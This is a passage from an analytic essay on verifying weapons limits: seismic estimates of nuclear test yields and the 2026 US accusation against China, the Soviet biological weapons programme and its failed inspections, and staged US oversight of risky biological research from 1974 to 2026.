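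- Kazakhstan: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *W*
- Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ *W*

A 150-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of about 6.1 in Kazakhstan but only 5.7 in Nevada by these formulas. The rock beneath eastern Kazakhstan is old and cold and carries seismic waves well, while the hotter rock beneath Nevada absorbs more of their energy. An analyst who put the Kazakh magnitude into the Nevada formula would estimate more than 450 kilotons, three times the limit. An analyst who allowed for only half of the difference would get about 260. Even with the right formula, an error of 0.1 in the magnitude changes the estimated yield by more than a third.

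American agencies knew that the two sites differed but disagreed about how much to correct for it. In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the limit, but conceded the evidence was ambiguous. Many academic seismologists thought the correction was too small, and in 1986 the CIA changed its method, which lowered its estimates. Two years later the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found the pattern of Soviet tests consistent with a 150-kiloton limit.

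The treaty already addressed this problem by requiring each side to tell the other about the geology of its test sites and the yields of past explosions there, so that analysts could calibrate their formulas. But this exchange would happen only on ratification. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* describes the treaty as stuck in the Senate during the Reagan years amid arguments over Soviet cheating, so suspicion of cheating delayed the exchange of data that could have eased those concerns.

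In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to measure one explosion at each other's test site, in the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists took part in a test in Nevada on 17 August, and Americans in one near Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The main American method used a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and electrical pulses showed how quickly it shortened. Scientists could then calculate the yield from the speed of the shock, without any assumption about the rock between Kazakhstan and a distant seismometer.

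The Soviet explosion was below 150 kilotons but produced a magnitude of about 6, which the Nevada formula would have converted to roughly 370 kilotons. The experiment showed that similar magnitudes from earlier explosions did not prove a breach, though it could not measure the yields of those explosions. In 1989 Soviet scientists published the yields of some older tests at the site, which fitted the same relation between magnitude and yield. A new protocol then gave each side the right to take measurements on site when the other planned a test above 50 kilotons. Both countries ratified the treaty, and it came into force in December 1990, seven weeks after the last Soviet test.

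The limit stopped very large explosions but had little effect on the total number of tests. The two countries together averaged about 46 tests a year from 1970 to 1975 and about 43 from 1976 to 1981. The American number fell while the Soviet number rose.

### The 1996 ban and the smallest explosions

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) forbids all nuclear explosions, which the negotiating countries took to mean any experiment that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. Subcritical experiments, which stay below that point, remain legal. Some of the hydronuclear experiments of 1960 and 1961 would have violated this standard, though most stayed subcritical.

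Robert Floyd heads the organisation in Vienna that monitors the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. His speech to diplomats, *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* (Floyd, 2026), contrasts more than 2,000 nuclear explosions in the 50 years before the treaty with fewer than a dozen announced tests in the 30 years since. This comparison gives the treaty too much credit for the initial drop, because the Soviet Union had stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992, when the Cold War was over and no treaty required them to stop. Floyd has a better case that the treaty helped keep testing rare afterwards, because it made resuming tests politically harder and made tests easier to detect.

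More than 300 monitoring stations measure vibrations in the ground, sea and air and sample the atmosphere for radioactive material. They can detect an explosion of about 500 tons anywhere. In *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*, an interview by Chernenko for a Russian newspaper, Floyd said that the designers had aimed only for 1,000 tons. He expects further improvement but says that the network will never register yields close to zero.

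Small explosions are hard to identify because small tremors are common, and analysts may be unable to tell what caused one even when instruments record it clearly. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, which produces strong compression waves, while an earthquake usually produces stronger sideways waves. This difference becomes unreliable when only one or two good stations have recorded the event.

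A tester can also muffle the signal by exploding the device in a large underground chamber, so less of the shock reaches the rock. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2012 study in which the US National Academies found that the best muffling on record, in a salt dome, made an explosion look 70 times smaller. The Academies expected a factor of only 20 to 40 in hard rock. They also thought a tester would struggle to predict the factor, which anyone trying to hide a test needs to know in advance.

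Seismometers can detect explosions much smaller than 500 tons near a known test site, because analysts can compare a new signal with records of past explosions there. In favourable cases they can detect a few tons. For still smaller yields, the treaty provides for consultation, confidence-building measures and on-site inspection. But inspections can begin only when the treaty enters into force, which requires ratification by nine more countries, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The 1974 treaty had the same weakness for 16 years, because its best means of settling a dispute also depended on ratification.

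### The allegations against Russia and China

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, accused China of secretly conducting a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020. He added that China had prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tons and had used muffling to hide its work. *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2026) quotes the speech, in which he also recalled an earlier American finding that Russia had carried out tests with a self-sustaining chain reaction. Air Force Times' *Commander heading US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests* dates the alleged Russian test to 2019. Both countries deny the charges.

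The test ban organisation replied twice, and the second reply was more cautious than the first. In *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026), issued on the day of the accusation, Floyd said that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at that time. Eleven days later, Floyd (2026) reported that it had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, both far below 500 tons. He said nobody could confidently establish the cause from these data alone. A Chinese ambassador, quoted by the Chinese Foreign Ministry (2026), had used the first statement to rebut the American charge, but the second does not rule out a Chinese test.

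American officials put the magnitude at 2.75. Extending the Kazakh formula down to such a small event gives about five tons for an ordinary explosion in hard rock, though this estimate is crude and could be wrong by several times. If a chamber had muffled the explosion by a factor of 20 to 40, the real yield would have been 100 to 200 tons. The signal is therefore compatible with the American account, but it is also compatible with a small earthquake. The Norwegian seismological foundation NORSAR found strong compression waves, as an explosion would produce, but noted that earthquakes can look similar and that it could not fix the location precisely. It neither confirmed nor refuted the charge.

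The public accusation came more than five years after the event. Detection took at most that long, and American agencies may have suspected a test much earlier. The State Department had already voiced concern in 2019 about activity at Lop Nur, the Chinese test site.

US officials used the accusation to argue for changing American policy. In October 2025 President Trump had said that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026) reported in February that the government was ready to carry out small explosions of its own. *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* (Salem, 2026) reported that Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, argued in August that the suspected Chinese tests justified preparing to resume testing.

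Others in the government were less keen to test. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center notes that the commander of American nuclear forces saw no need to test warheads, and that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, argued that experiments without nuclear yield were enough. Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, said in a September speech, *The CTBT at 30* (2026), that the administration had taken no active steps that year towards explosive tests. Kimball, who opposes testing, believed the White House was still exploring its options.

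At the end of September, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the American weapons laboratories, set off conventional explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve the detection of muffled tests. Its announcement (NNSA, 2026) repeated the accusation against China. A few days earlier, Russia had said it would respond if the United States tested, as Shorouk News' *موسكو تتوعد بإجراءات مضادة مناسبة* reported. In November, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their declaration contained no timetable and no plan for arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

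In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, proposed that the United States, Russia and China let one another bring radiation detectors to their subcritical experiments, an arrangement similar to the 1988 experiment. It could begin before ratification and could show whether current experiments stay within the treaty, though it would not settle what happened in June 2020.

### Whether the limits slowed weapons development

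There is a strong case that the 1963 and 1974 treaties mainly moved weapons work out of sight. Both still allowed the laboratories to test new designs, and the laboratories did so hundreds of times. The moratorium also came late. Thorn and Westervelt write that by October 1958 the United States had already carried out the key tests behind its later multiple-warhead and cruise missiles.

Since 1992 the American programme has depended on computer simulation, subcritical experiments and other laboratory work, so a ban on explosions did not end weapons research. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that the directors of the weapons laboratories have certified the programme every year since 1996. These certifications weaken the warning that a country cannot maintain its weapons without testing them. But maintaining proven designs is easier than developing new ones, and the laboratories began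 with data from more than 1,000 tests.

A full test ban limits what a country can develop in secret. In boosted weapons, a little fusion fuel increases the yield of the fission bomb, but the boosting starts only after a considerable nuclear yield, so hydronuclear experiments contribute almost nothing to the design of new ones. Thorn and Westervelt make this point as critics of test bans, which makes it more convincing. According to the National Academies study, hidden tests below 100 tons could help with safety and with simple low-yield weapons, while those between 100 tons and a kiloton could help a country improve its designs. If China did test at a few hundred tons, it may have learned something useful, though far less than from a full series of tests.

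The ban also affects countries unequally. China is known to have carried out 45 tests before it stopped in 1996, while the United States carried out more than 1,000. Specialists quoted in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) warned that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up. The ban preserves the American lead in test data, so the United States has more reason to keep it and China has more to gain from testing in secret.

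## The Soviet biological weapons programme under a ban without inspection

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons entirely but gave no country the right to inspect another. No instrument outside a laboratory can show whether it is making a vaccine or a weapon, whereas seismometers can record a nuclear explosion thousands of kilometres away. The Soviet Union signed the convention while secretly expanding its own programme, which became by far the largest ever, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

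### What the convention forbids

Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that have no "justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". They also give up weapons and equipment for using such agents in war. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *The Biological Weapons Convention* notes that the ban is not absolute. A country may keep dangerous microbes to develop vaccines or test protective clothing, and its own government judges how much it needs. The same culture can therefore be legal or illegal depending on its intended use.

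A British draft of the treaty would have banned weapons research and allowed on-site inspections. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, recounts how the United States and the Soviet Union dropped both provisions when they negotiated the final text. The Soviet government had resisted foreign inspectors in the nuclear test talks too, and the United States had already decided to give up biological weapons whatever other countries did.

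A country that suspects cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there and Russia inherited it. The British microbiologist David Kelly (2002), in *Verification Yearbook 2002*, expected Russia to veto any inquiry into its own programme.

### The Soviet expansion

President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in November 1969. At about the same time, the Soviet leadership decided to enlarge its own, which dated from 1928. Leitenberg dates the approval to the end of 1971, while *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971. Both place it before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972.

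Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, founded in 1973, which looked like part of the civilian medical industry but answered to a military directorate. The Soviet Union had a large industry making drugs and food supplements from microbes, which gave Biopreparat an innocent explanation for its buildings and equipment. Kanatjan Alibekov, a deputy director who later defected and took the name Ken Alibek, estimated that it employed about 40,000 people, including some 9,000 scientists and engineers. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports his estimate that the whole programme employed about 70,000. These are one man's figures, though he was well placed to know. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities across several ministries.

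The evidence on motives is weaker, because the Soviet records of the decision remain secret. For their history of the programme, Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed scientists who had worked in it, but none of these scientists had clearance to know about decisions at the top. Zilinskas gives a large role to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. Soviet biology was far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics, and Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. He reportedly said the party leadership would pay nothing for ten new drugs but would give full support to one weapon. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the weapons programme, needed a new argument for it because some officers thought it pointless alongside nuclear weapons. Both men could argue that the Americans would soon turn genetic engineering into weapons.

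The KGB also told many people in the programme that the United States was cheating, and all the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended such briefings. When the Soviet health minister visited former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, as they were becoming cancer research centres, he complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet officials could always claim that the weapons work had moved to universities and companies, and the United States had no agreed way to prove otherwise.

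American agencies had made the suspicion worse. After November 1969 the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence, falsely, that a covert American programme was continuing. They stopped in mid-1971, after the White House and the CIA found out. Leitenberg concludes from his interviews that the deception did not affect the Soviet decision, and notes that it does not appear in the Communist Party papers he obtained. But those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so they are poor evidence about a decision taken in 1971. Zilinskas thinks that senior intelligence officers must have known that the American programme had ended but did not necessarily tell the people below them. If so, the belief in American cheating probably motivated the scientists more than it persuaded the leadership.

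Zilinskas also lists the high probability of keeping the programme secret among the reasons for starting it. A weapon that the enemy doesn't know about cannot deter an attack, but secrecy offered the chance of surprise, since the other side would have prepared no defence.

### The Sverdlovsk release

Soviet officials already knew that this work could endanger the public. In the late 1930s a scientist at a military institute near Moscow caught plague while working on a vaccine and travelled into the city without knowing he was infected. He infected two people there, and all three died. Zilinskas credits the local health authorities with acting quickly enough to stop the disease from spreading further. The government moved the institute to an island.

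In April 1979 people began to die of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million now called Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. American agencies suspected that spores had escaped from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented the official explanation in the United States. They described 96 patients, 79 of whom they said had caught the disease by eating. The American scientists who heard them found the account plausible but wanted more evidence.

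Four of those Americans were on the team that finally reached the city in June 1992. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, worked from a government list of 68 dead whose families were due compensation, along with gravestones, surviving hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. They also interviewed survivors and the relatives and friends of the dead. From these sources they identified 77 cases, 66 of them fatal.

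The team was then able to work out where 66 of the patients, living and dead, had probably been in the daytime during the first week of April. It placed 60 of them in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, as far as 50 kilometres away. Contaminated meat would be unlikely to produce such a pattern.

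Five victims who lived and worked outside the strip helped to fix the date. All five had attended classes for military reservists that began on Monday 2 April at an army base inside the strip. The earliest onset the team could date was on 4 April. Records from the city's airport showed that between those dates the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, when it did so for most of the day. During the rest of the month it blew from that direction in fewer than 2 percent of readings. Meselson and colleagues concluded that the spores had escaped from Compound 19 that Monday. The autopsies supported this conclusion. Meselson (1993) had explained a year earlier, in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic*, that the lesions showed the victims had inhaled the spores.

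The study describes no warning from the military to the city's doctors, who confirmed anthrax only on 11 April. At least 21 people had died by the end of that day, according to the dates in the team's list of cases. Most victims fell ill more than a week after breathing in the spores, so a prompt warning would have left time to give antibiotics to people who had been downwind. Staff at Compound 19 may not have noticed the release in time to give such a warning, and its officials later said they knew of no escape.

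Once doctors had a diagnosis, most new patients went to a single hospital, and medical teams gave antibiotics to their households. Clinics vaccinated about 80 percent of the 59,000 people eligible in the worst affected district. But the authorities also seized meat at roadblocks and warned people about sick animals, which could not help anyone who had already inhaled spores.

Secrecy also kept other laboratories from learning how to avoid a similar accident. After the Baneberry leak in Nevada, American investigators identified the cause within months and the Atomic Energy Commission changed its reviews. Fifteen years after Sverdlovsk, Meselson and colleagues still could not say what work had been done at Compound 19 or how the spores got out. Soviet investigators may have known, but scientists elsewhere could not use their findings.

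In May 1992 a Russian newspaper quoted President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time, as saying the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause". He gave no details, and the head of his own disarmament committee soon expressed doubt. Yeltsin also acknowledged that year that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme in breach of the convention. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia withdrew that admission and has since maintained that the work was purely defensive.

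Anthrax does not pass from person to person, so the people who died were all near the laboratory or downwind of it. Biopreparat also worked on smallpox, which spreads between people. If that virus had escaped, it could have harmed countries that had no part in the programme.

### How the inspections broke down

Western governments had suspected a Soviet programme since Sverdlovsk, but they learned its scale only in late 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that the programme was ten times larger than British and American intelligence had estimated. Detection therefore came more than 14 years after the convention took effect in March 1975.

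Under pressure from Britain and the United States, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev allowed their experts to visit four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. Kelly, who took part in every visit, describes how the hosts closed off laboratories by falsely claiming they were under quarantine and passed off test chambers as agricultural equipment. Long negotiations before the visits had given the hosts time to clean up. Alibek, who had been on the Soviet side, confirmed the deception after he defected.

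In September 1992 the three countries signed an agreement intended to make such visits regular. Russia accepted visits to its non-military biological sites at any time, and working groups were to settle the details. British and American teams visited four sites in 1993 and 1994, one of which they had already seen in 1991. At the other three they found signs of weapons work since 1975, including space for munitions-filling lines. But the agreement allowed only four sites in each round, and the Russians defined a site by its legal ownership, so visitors who wanted to see a suspicious building next door under different ownership had to give up a visit somewhere else.

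The military laboratories were the main obstacle. Russia never opened them, and its October 1994 account of its past programme fell well short of what the other two countries expected. Russia also insisted on making its own visits. Kelly thinks this drew attention away from Russia, although it kept the process going. Leitenberg blames the Russian negotiators, who in his view deliberately made the talks fail, and Yeltsin, who lost interest. Kelly agrees that Russian refusals were a major cause but also faults the Western side for not keeping up the pressure while it had other business with Moscow. The last step was a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996, which the Americans never answered.

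### What cheating cost

A government that secretly breaks a ban has little to fear if nobody can check compliance. Even after Pasechnik exposed the Soviet programme, little punishment followed. American and British leaders and officials raised it with the Soviet government as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991, and Gorbachev, who knew about it, denied that it existed. Yeltsin promised to dismiss the officers in charge but did not. Western governments had reasons not to press harder, because Gorbachev was losing control of his country and they had other matters to settle with him and Yeltsin.

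Meanwhile, the countries that kept the ban were unknowingly falling behind, because they had stopped developing such weapons and could not prepare defences against Soviet ones they did not know about. It is less clear how far behind they fell. Leitenberg writes that the Soviet stockpile in 1990 still consisted of older, genetically unmodified strains, and that its delivery systems could reach Europe, China and Alaska but not the rest of the continental United States.

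The lack of inspection also hurt countries that obeyed the ban, because they could not prove that they had. The United States had ended its programme, but the KGB could keep telling Soviet scientists that the Americans were racing ahead, so the scientists were competing with a programme that no longer existed.

### The inspection protocol of 2001

In 1992 government experts began to study how inspectors might check compliance, and from 1995 to 2001 the convention's members negotiated a protocol. The draft would have required governments to declare certain laboratories and factories, accept visits to them, and allow investigations when another member suspected a breach. The United States rejected it in July 2001.

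One American objection was that permitted and forbidden work look alike. A vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use the same equipment, so an inspector might find nothing conclusive at an illegal site, and a cheating government could then cite the visit as proof of innocence. The other objection was that inspectors might take commercial secrets or learn about American defences against biological attack. The Russian visits of 1994 had already frightened the drug industry. Pfizer was so worried about two of its sites that it let the Russians in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly believes that hostility from Pfizer, and later from the industry's trade association, contributed to the American decision.

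Kelly's experience provides a partial answer to the first objection. Inspectors can compare a building with the owner's explanation of it, and in Russia they found production halls and safety equipment far beyond what the stated work needed. But they never found conclusive proof, and they relied heavily on information from defectors, which inspectors on a routine visit would seldom have. Kelly doubted that any procedure yet devised could establish whether Russia had permanently given up biological weapons. Supporters of the protocol could reply that even a moderate chance of exposure makes inspection useful, because cheating becomes riskier and more expensive to hide.

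There is a better answer to the fear that inspections would expose company secrets. Kelly thought the visits to Pfizer were uncomfortable but probably did not harm its commercial interests. When Russians visited Evans Medical in Liverpool, which they suspected of making anthrax, government advisers helped the company give them access and show that it was doing nothing illegal. That visit shows that a company can admit inspectors and still control what they see, though one success does not prove that every company's secrets would be safe.

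### The talks of 2025 and 2026

For two decades after 2001 the members made little progress on verification. In 2022 they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. Dando and Whitby (2024) quote the president of that year's review conference, Leonardo Bencini, who said that every option would be open for discussion, including verification and legally binding measures.

The group hoped to finish in December 2025, and its chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, circulated a draft final report that October. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) reports that the members could not agree on it, and they scheduled another session for February 2026. The August 2026 session also ended with only a procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), although delegates kept revising the draft.

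NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes measurable progress in August on a proposed body to track developments in science and technology. Delegates still disagreed widely on transfers of materials and equipment. Some governments want easier access for peaceful work, while others want to keep their right to refuse exports. The working group's report must cover seven subjects, including compliance and verification. The group has five working days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before it reports to a review conference in 2027. Its report will only make recommendations, so even an agreed text would not by itself give anyone the right to inspect a laboratory.

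## Approval in steps for risky biological research

The Biological Weapons Convention leaves each government to judge what its own laboratories may do for peaceful purposes. In the United States, biologists themselves proposed the first limits on a new kind of experiment in 1974 because they feared it might create germs that nobody could control. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, turned the limits into detailed rules two years later.

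### From the 1974 pause to the NIH guidelines

The new technique was recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms so that bacteria will copy it. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, traces the alarm about it to 1971, when a colleague urged the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg not to put genes from a monkey virus into bacteria. Berg dropped the experiment, but by 1973 others were splicing genes. In July 1974 a committee he chaired asked biologists to stop certain experiments until someone could assess the hazards. The committee could not enforce this pause, but Cook-Deegan knows of no breach.

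In February 1975 about 150 people, 60 of them from other countries, met at Asilomar in California to decide how paused research on recombinant DNA could resume. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules*, recommended matching the strength of containment to the estimated risk and reviewing the match as knowledge improved. They put most trust in biological barriers, which still work when staff make mistakes. These barriers were bacteria too delicate to survive outside a laboratory and DNA carriers that could not spread to other bacteria.

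The NIH guidelines of June 1976 set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories, and separate grades for the biological barriers. They required higher levels for riskier experiments and banned a few experiments altogether. An advisory committee examined each new combination of bacterium and carrier, and scientists could use a combination only after the NIH director certified it. The guidelines were binding on institutions that received NIH money, and privately funded researchers generally followed them too.

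NIH soon began to loosen the rules. In his memoir, Fredrickson, its director at the time, dates their revision to 1976–78 and their winding down to 1979–81. Scientists had found that bacteria exchange genes in nature anyway, and tests of the weakened bacteria showed that the barriers held. Congress considered 16 bills to regulate the research and passed none. Cook-Deegan thinks a strict law would have been a serious error, because the feared hazards proved slight and a law would have been harder to relax than guidelines.

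### The insulin race

Several groups were working around the clock to be the first to copy the gene for insulin, which could bring fame and perhaps a valuable patent. Scientists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) wanted to use a new carrier for the gene, called pBR322. In December 1976, a colleague asked NIH to approve it. The advisory committee, which met only four times a year, gave provisional approval in January but wanted more data, and the director did not certify the carrier until 7 July.

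Axel Ullrich, a researcher at UCSF, started work with the plasmid pBR322 after hearing by telephone that NIH had approved it. On 4 February 1977 he learned that it still lacked certification, but he and his colleagues went on studying the copies they had already made. By 2 March he had confirmed that they had the rat insulin gene, the first mammalian gene anyone had copied. William Rutter, who headed his department, informally told an NIH deputy director, and Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. Neither Rutter nor the laboratory's director, Howard Goodman, made a formal report. The NIH office that oversaw the guidelines learned of the breach only on 9 September, when a journalist called.

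UCSF said that Ullrich had repeated the work with another carrier, which NIH certified on 18 April. The group submitted its paper three weeks later. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that other scientists questioned this speed and that a Harvard group was taking much longer on similar experiments.

In 1995 a federal judge found that the published data had come from pBR322. The genetic fragments in the paper matched those in Ullrich's notes on the earlier work too closely to be chance. The judge also found that commercial interests had driven the continued use of the results. Goodman had begun talks with two companies within days of learning of the success, and he wrote in his notes of a call to one of them, "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet." The judge declared the university's patent unenforceable. An appeals court reversed that part of the ruling in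 1997 because the choice of carrier did not affect whether the invention deserved a patent. It struck down the disputed claims on other grounds.

The review held back pBR322, a carrier that data arriving in May 1977 showed to be among the safest available. Cook-Deegan judges the carrier that NIH certified first to be less safe. The direct delay to UCSF was short, since only about seven weeks separated the group's first success from the certification of the alternative. But the group had already put off some experiments while it waited for NIH, and nobody has worked out how much time its rivals lost by obeying.

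The guidelines had a clearer effect on the race for human insulin. They required the highest level of containment for work with the natural human gene, so in 1978 the Harvard group had to borrow a laboratory at Porton Down, a British military research centre, where its experiment failed. Genentech and its partners at the City of Hope hospital built the gene chemically instead, which the guidelines restricted much less, and announced their success that September. The rules therefore influenced who won and how, but they didn't stop the race. Johnson, who led research at the drug company Eli Lilly, wrote in *Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* (1983) that work on the drug had begun before there were any federal guidelines for large-scale production. American regulators approved the drug in 1982.

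### Making pathogens more dangerous

In gain-of-function research, scientists may deliberately make a pathogen more dangerous to learn what a future epidemic could look like, whereas the worry about recombinant DNA was that they might create a dangerous organism by accident. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each produced a form of bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

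American advisers first asked the two groups to withhold key details, then agreed in 2012 that they could publish. Both groups had already finished their experiments, so the advisers could restrict only what others learned from them. Flu researchers voluntarily paused such work in January 2012 and resumed it a year later.

In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause halted 21 projects, and NIH later exempted 10 of them. It ended in December 2017, when a panel in NIH's parent department began to review proposals. In its first five years the panel examined only three projects. NIH decided which proposals to send to it, and the rules left out most work on vaccines and disease surveillance. The low number could mean that few scientists wanted to do such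 research, or that most of it never reached the panel.

In 2024, the U.S. government issued a broader policy covering research that experts could reasonably expect to create or use pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federally funded dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a new policy within 120 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that universities had already prepared for the 2024 rules when NIH withdrew its instructions for carrying them out.

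The replacement policy came more than ten months late. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that the White House had no practical reason to miss its deadline. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for experiments that could seriously harm society and that aim at, or run a substantial risk of, any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, infect new species or resist vaccines. If it is unclear whether a project fits this description, an independent federal body reviews it, normally within 90 days, and advises the funding agency on whether it does. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the policy and reads it as barring experiments like those of Fouchier and Kawaoka.

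Under the 1976 guidelines, a laboratory could do most kinds of riskier work if it built stronger containment. The 2026 policy bans the most dangerous research even with stronger containment. Reviewers decide whether a project falls under the ban and examine its safety plan, which has to keep the project from becoming banned research.

Earlier policies relied on lists, but this definition depends on expected results, so it can cover a pathogen that nobody has thought to list. However, competent scientists may disagree about what an experiment is likely to produce. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, an office in NIH's parent department, calls the policy "a single, clear standard" on its page *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Even some scientists who favour tighter rules fear that the policy's vague wording will cause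 confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

In late 2026 the new system was not yet working. In *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH told scientists that projects it had flagged as potentially dangerous would stay paused until it had its own detailed rules. The policy gave agencies until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions, although another passage allows them until January. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes from late November, still includes no such guidance from NIH. Scientists whose projects stopped in 2025 have therefore waited well over a year without being able to argue their case before the new review body. Staged approval requires a reviewer who can approve the work, so for these scientists the process has been simply a halt.

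### What researchers report about their own work

Under the 2026 policy, the lead researcher applying for funding makes the first judgement, declaring in writing whether the proposal is dangerous or potentially dangerous. The researcher's institution certifies the declaration. The review body may audit up to 25 percent of the declarations that report no danger. Anyone who deliberately makes a false declaration can lose federal funding for up to five years.

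In the simple race at the start, with a 20 percent chance of disaster, a reviewer needed more than a three-in-eight chance of stopping a lone fast developer. A one-in-four chance of an audit is too low to deter the developer alone, so the penalty must be large enough to compensate. On a scale where the prize is worth 100, the penalty must exceed 40, even if every audit uncovers the truth. Five years without grants could easily ruin a university laboratory but would matter much less to a company with private investors.

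Reviewers also depend on laboratories to report accidents. Under the present rules, institutions have 30 days to report significant accidents, but must report at once if someone may have been exposed at either of the two highest biosafety levels (NIH, 2026). In August NIH proposed replacing these rules with a policy on all biological hazards, which would require reports of any incident at those levels. The policy would also cover privately funded work at any institution that receives NIH money, according to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026). NIH had not adopted the draft by late November.

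Official inquiries have found long delays in reporting evidence of danger. In 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention investigated how one of its laboratories had sent out a flu sample contaminated with dangerous bird flu. Staff had known for about six weeks before the agency's leaders heard of it. In 2023 the health department's inspector general examined grants to EcoHealth Alliance, an American organisation that passed NIH money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. One of EcoHealth's progress reports had arrived nearly two years late. It described mice falling sicker from an altered bat coronavirus than from the original. These cases don't show how many accidents laboratories never report.

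Oversight is even harder abroad. After the covid pandemic, the Wuhan institute refused to cooperate with its American partner, and investigators could not obtain records of research that NIH had paid for, according to The Economist's *America has slashed funding for biomedical science abroad*. The campaign group PETA, which opposes animal experiments, reviewed 70 annual reports that foreign laboratories had filed on animal research and found that 67 declared no violations, according to Freedom Bunker's *Something Went Terribly Wrong In This NIH-Funded Bat Virus Experiment* (2026). The reports concern animal welfare more than public safety, but NIH inspected these laboratories only by video, with months of notice, so it had little means of checking them.

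In one Australian study of a lethal bat virus, the lead scientist promptly told NIH in May 2023 that animals had become infected. The laboratory's ethics committee suspended the work within weeks, but NIH's animal welfare office did not learn of the suspension until April 2024, more than ten months later.

The system mostly does not cover privately funded research. Institutions that take federal money must report potentially dangerous private projects once a year. The 2026 policy only encourages others to adopt similar controls, and it acknowledges that stopping all such work would require a new law. A Senate bill, the *Risky Research Review Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board.

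A scientist can also bypass review. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, was waiting for permission to treat a blood disease by putting new genes into patients' cells. His university had been considering the plan for 14 months, and four outside experts had called it premature. He treated one patient in Israel and one in Italy, and falsely told both that he would not use recombinant DNA. The university rejected the plan the day after he treated the second patient. Rumours reached NIH within weeks, and a newspaper published the story in October. Cline resigned as head of his department and lost several grants.

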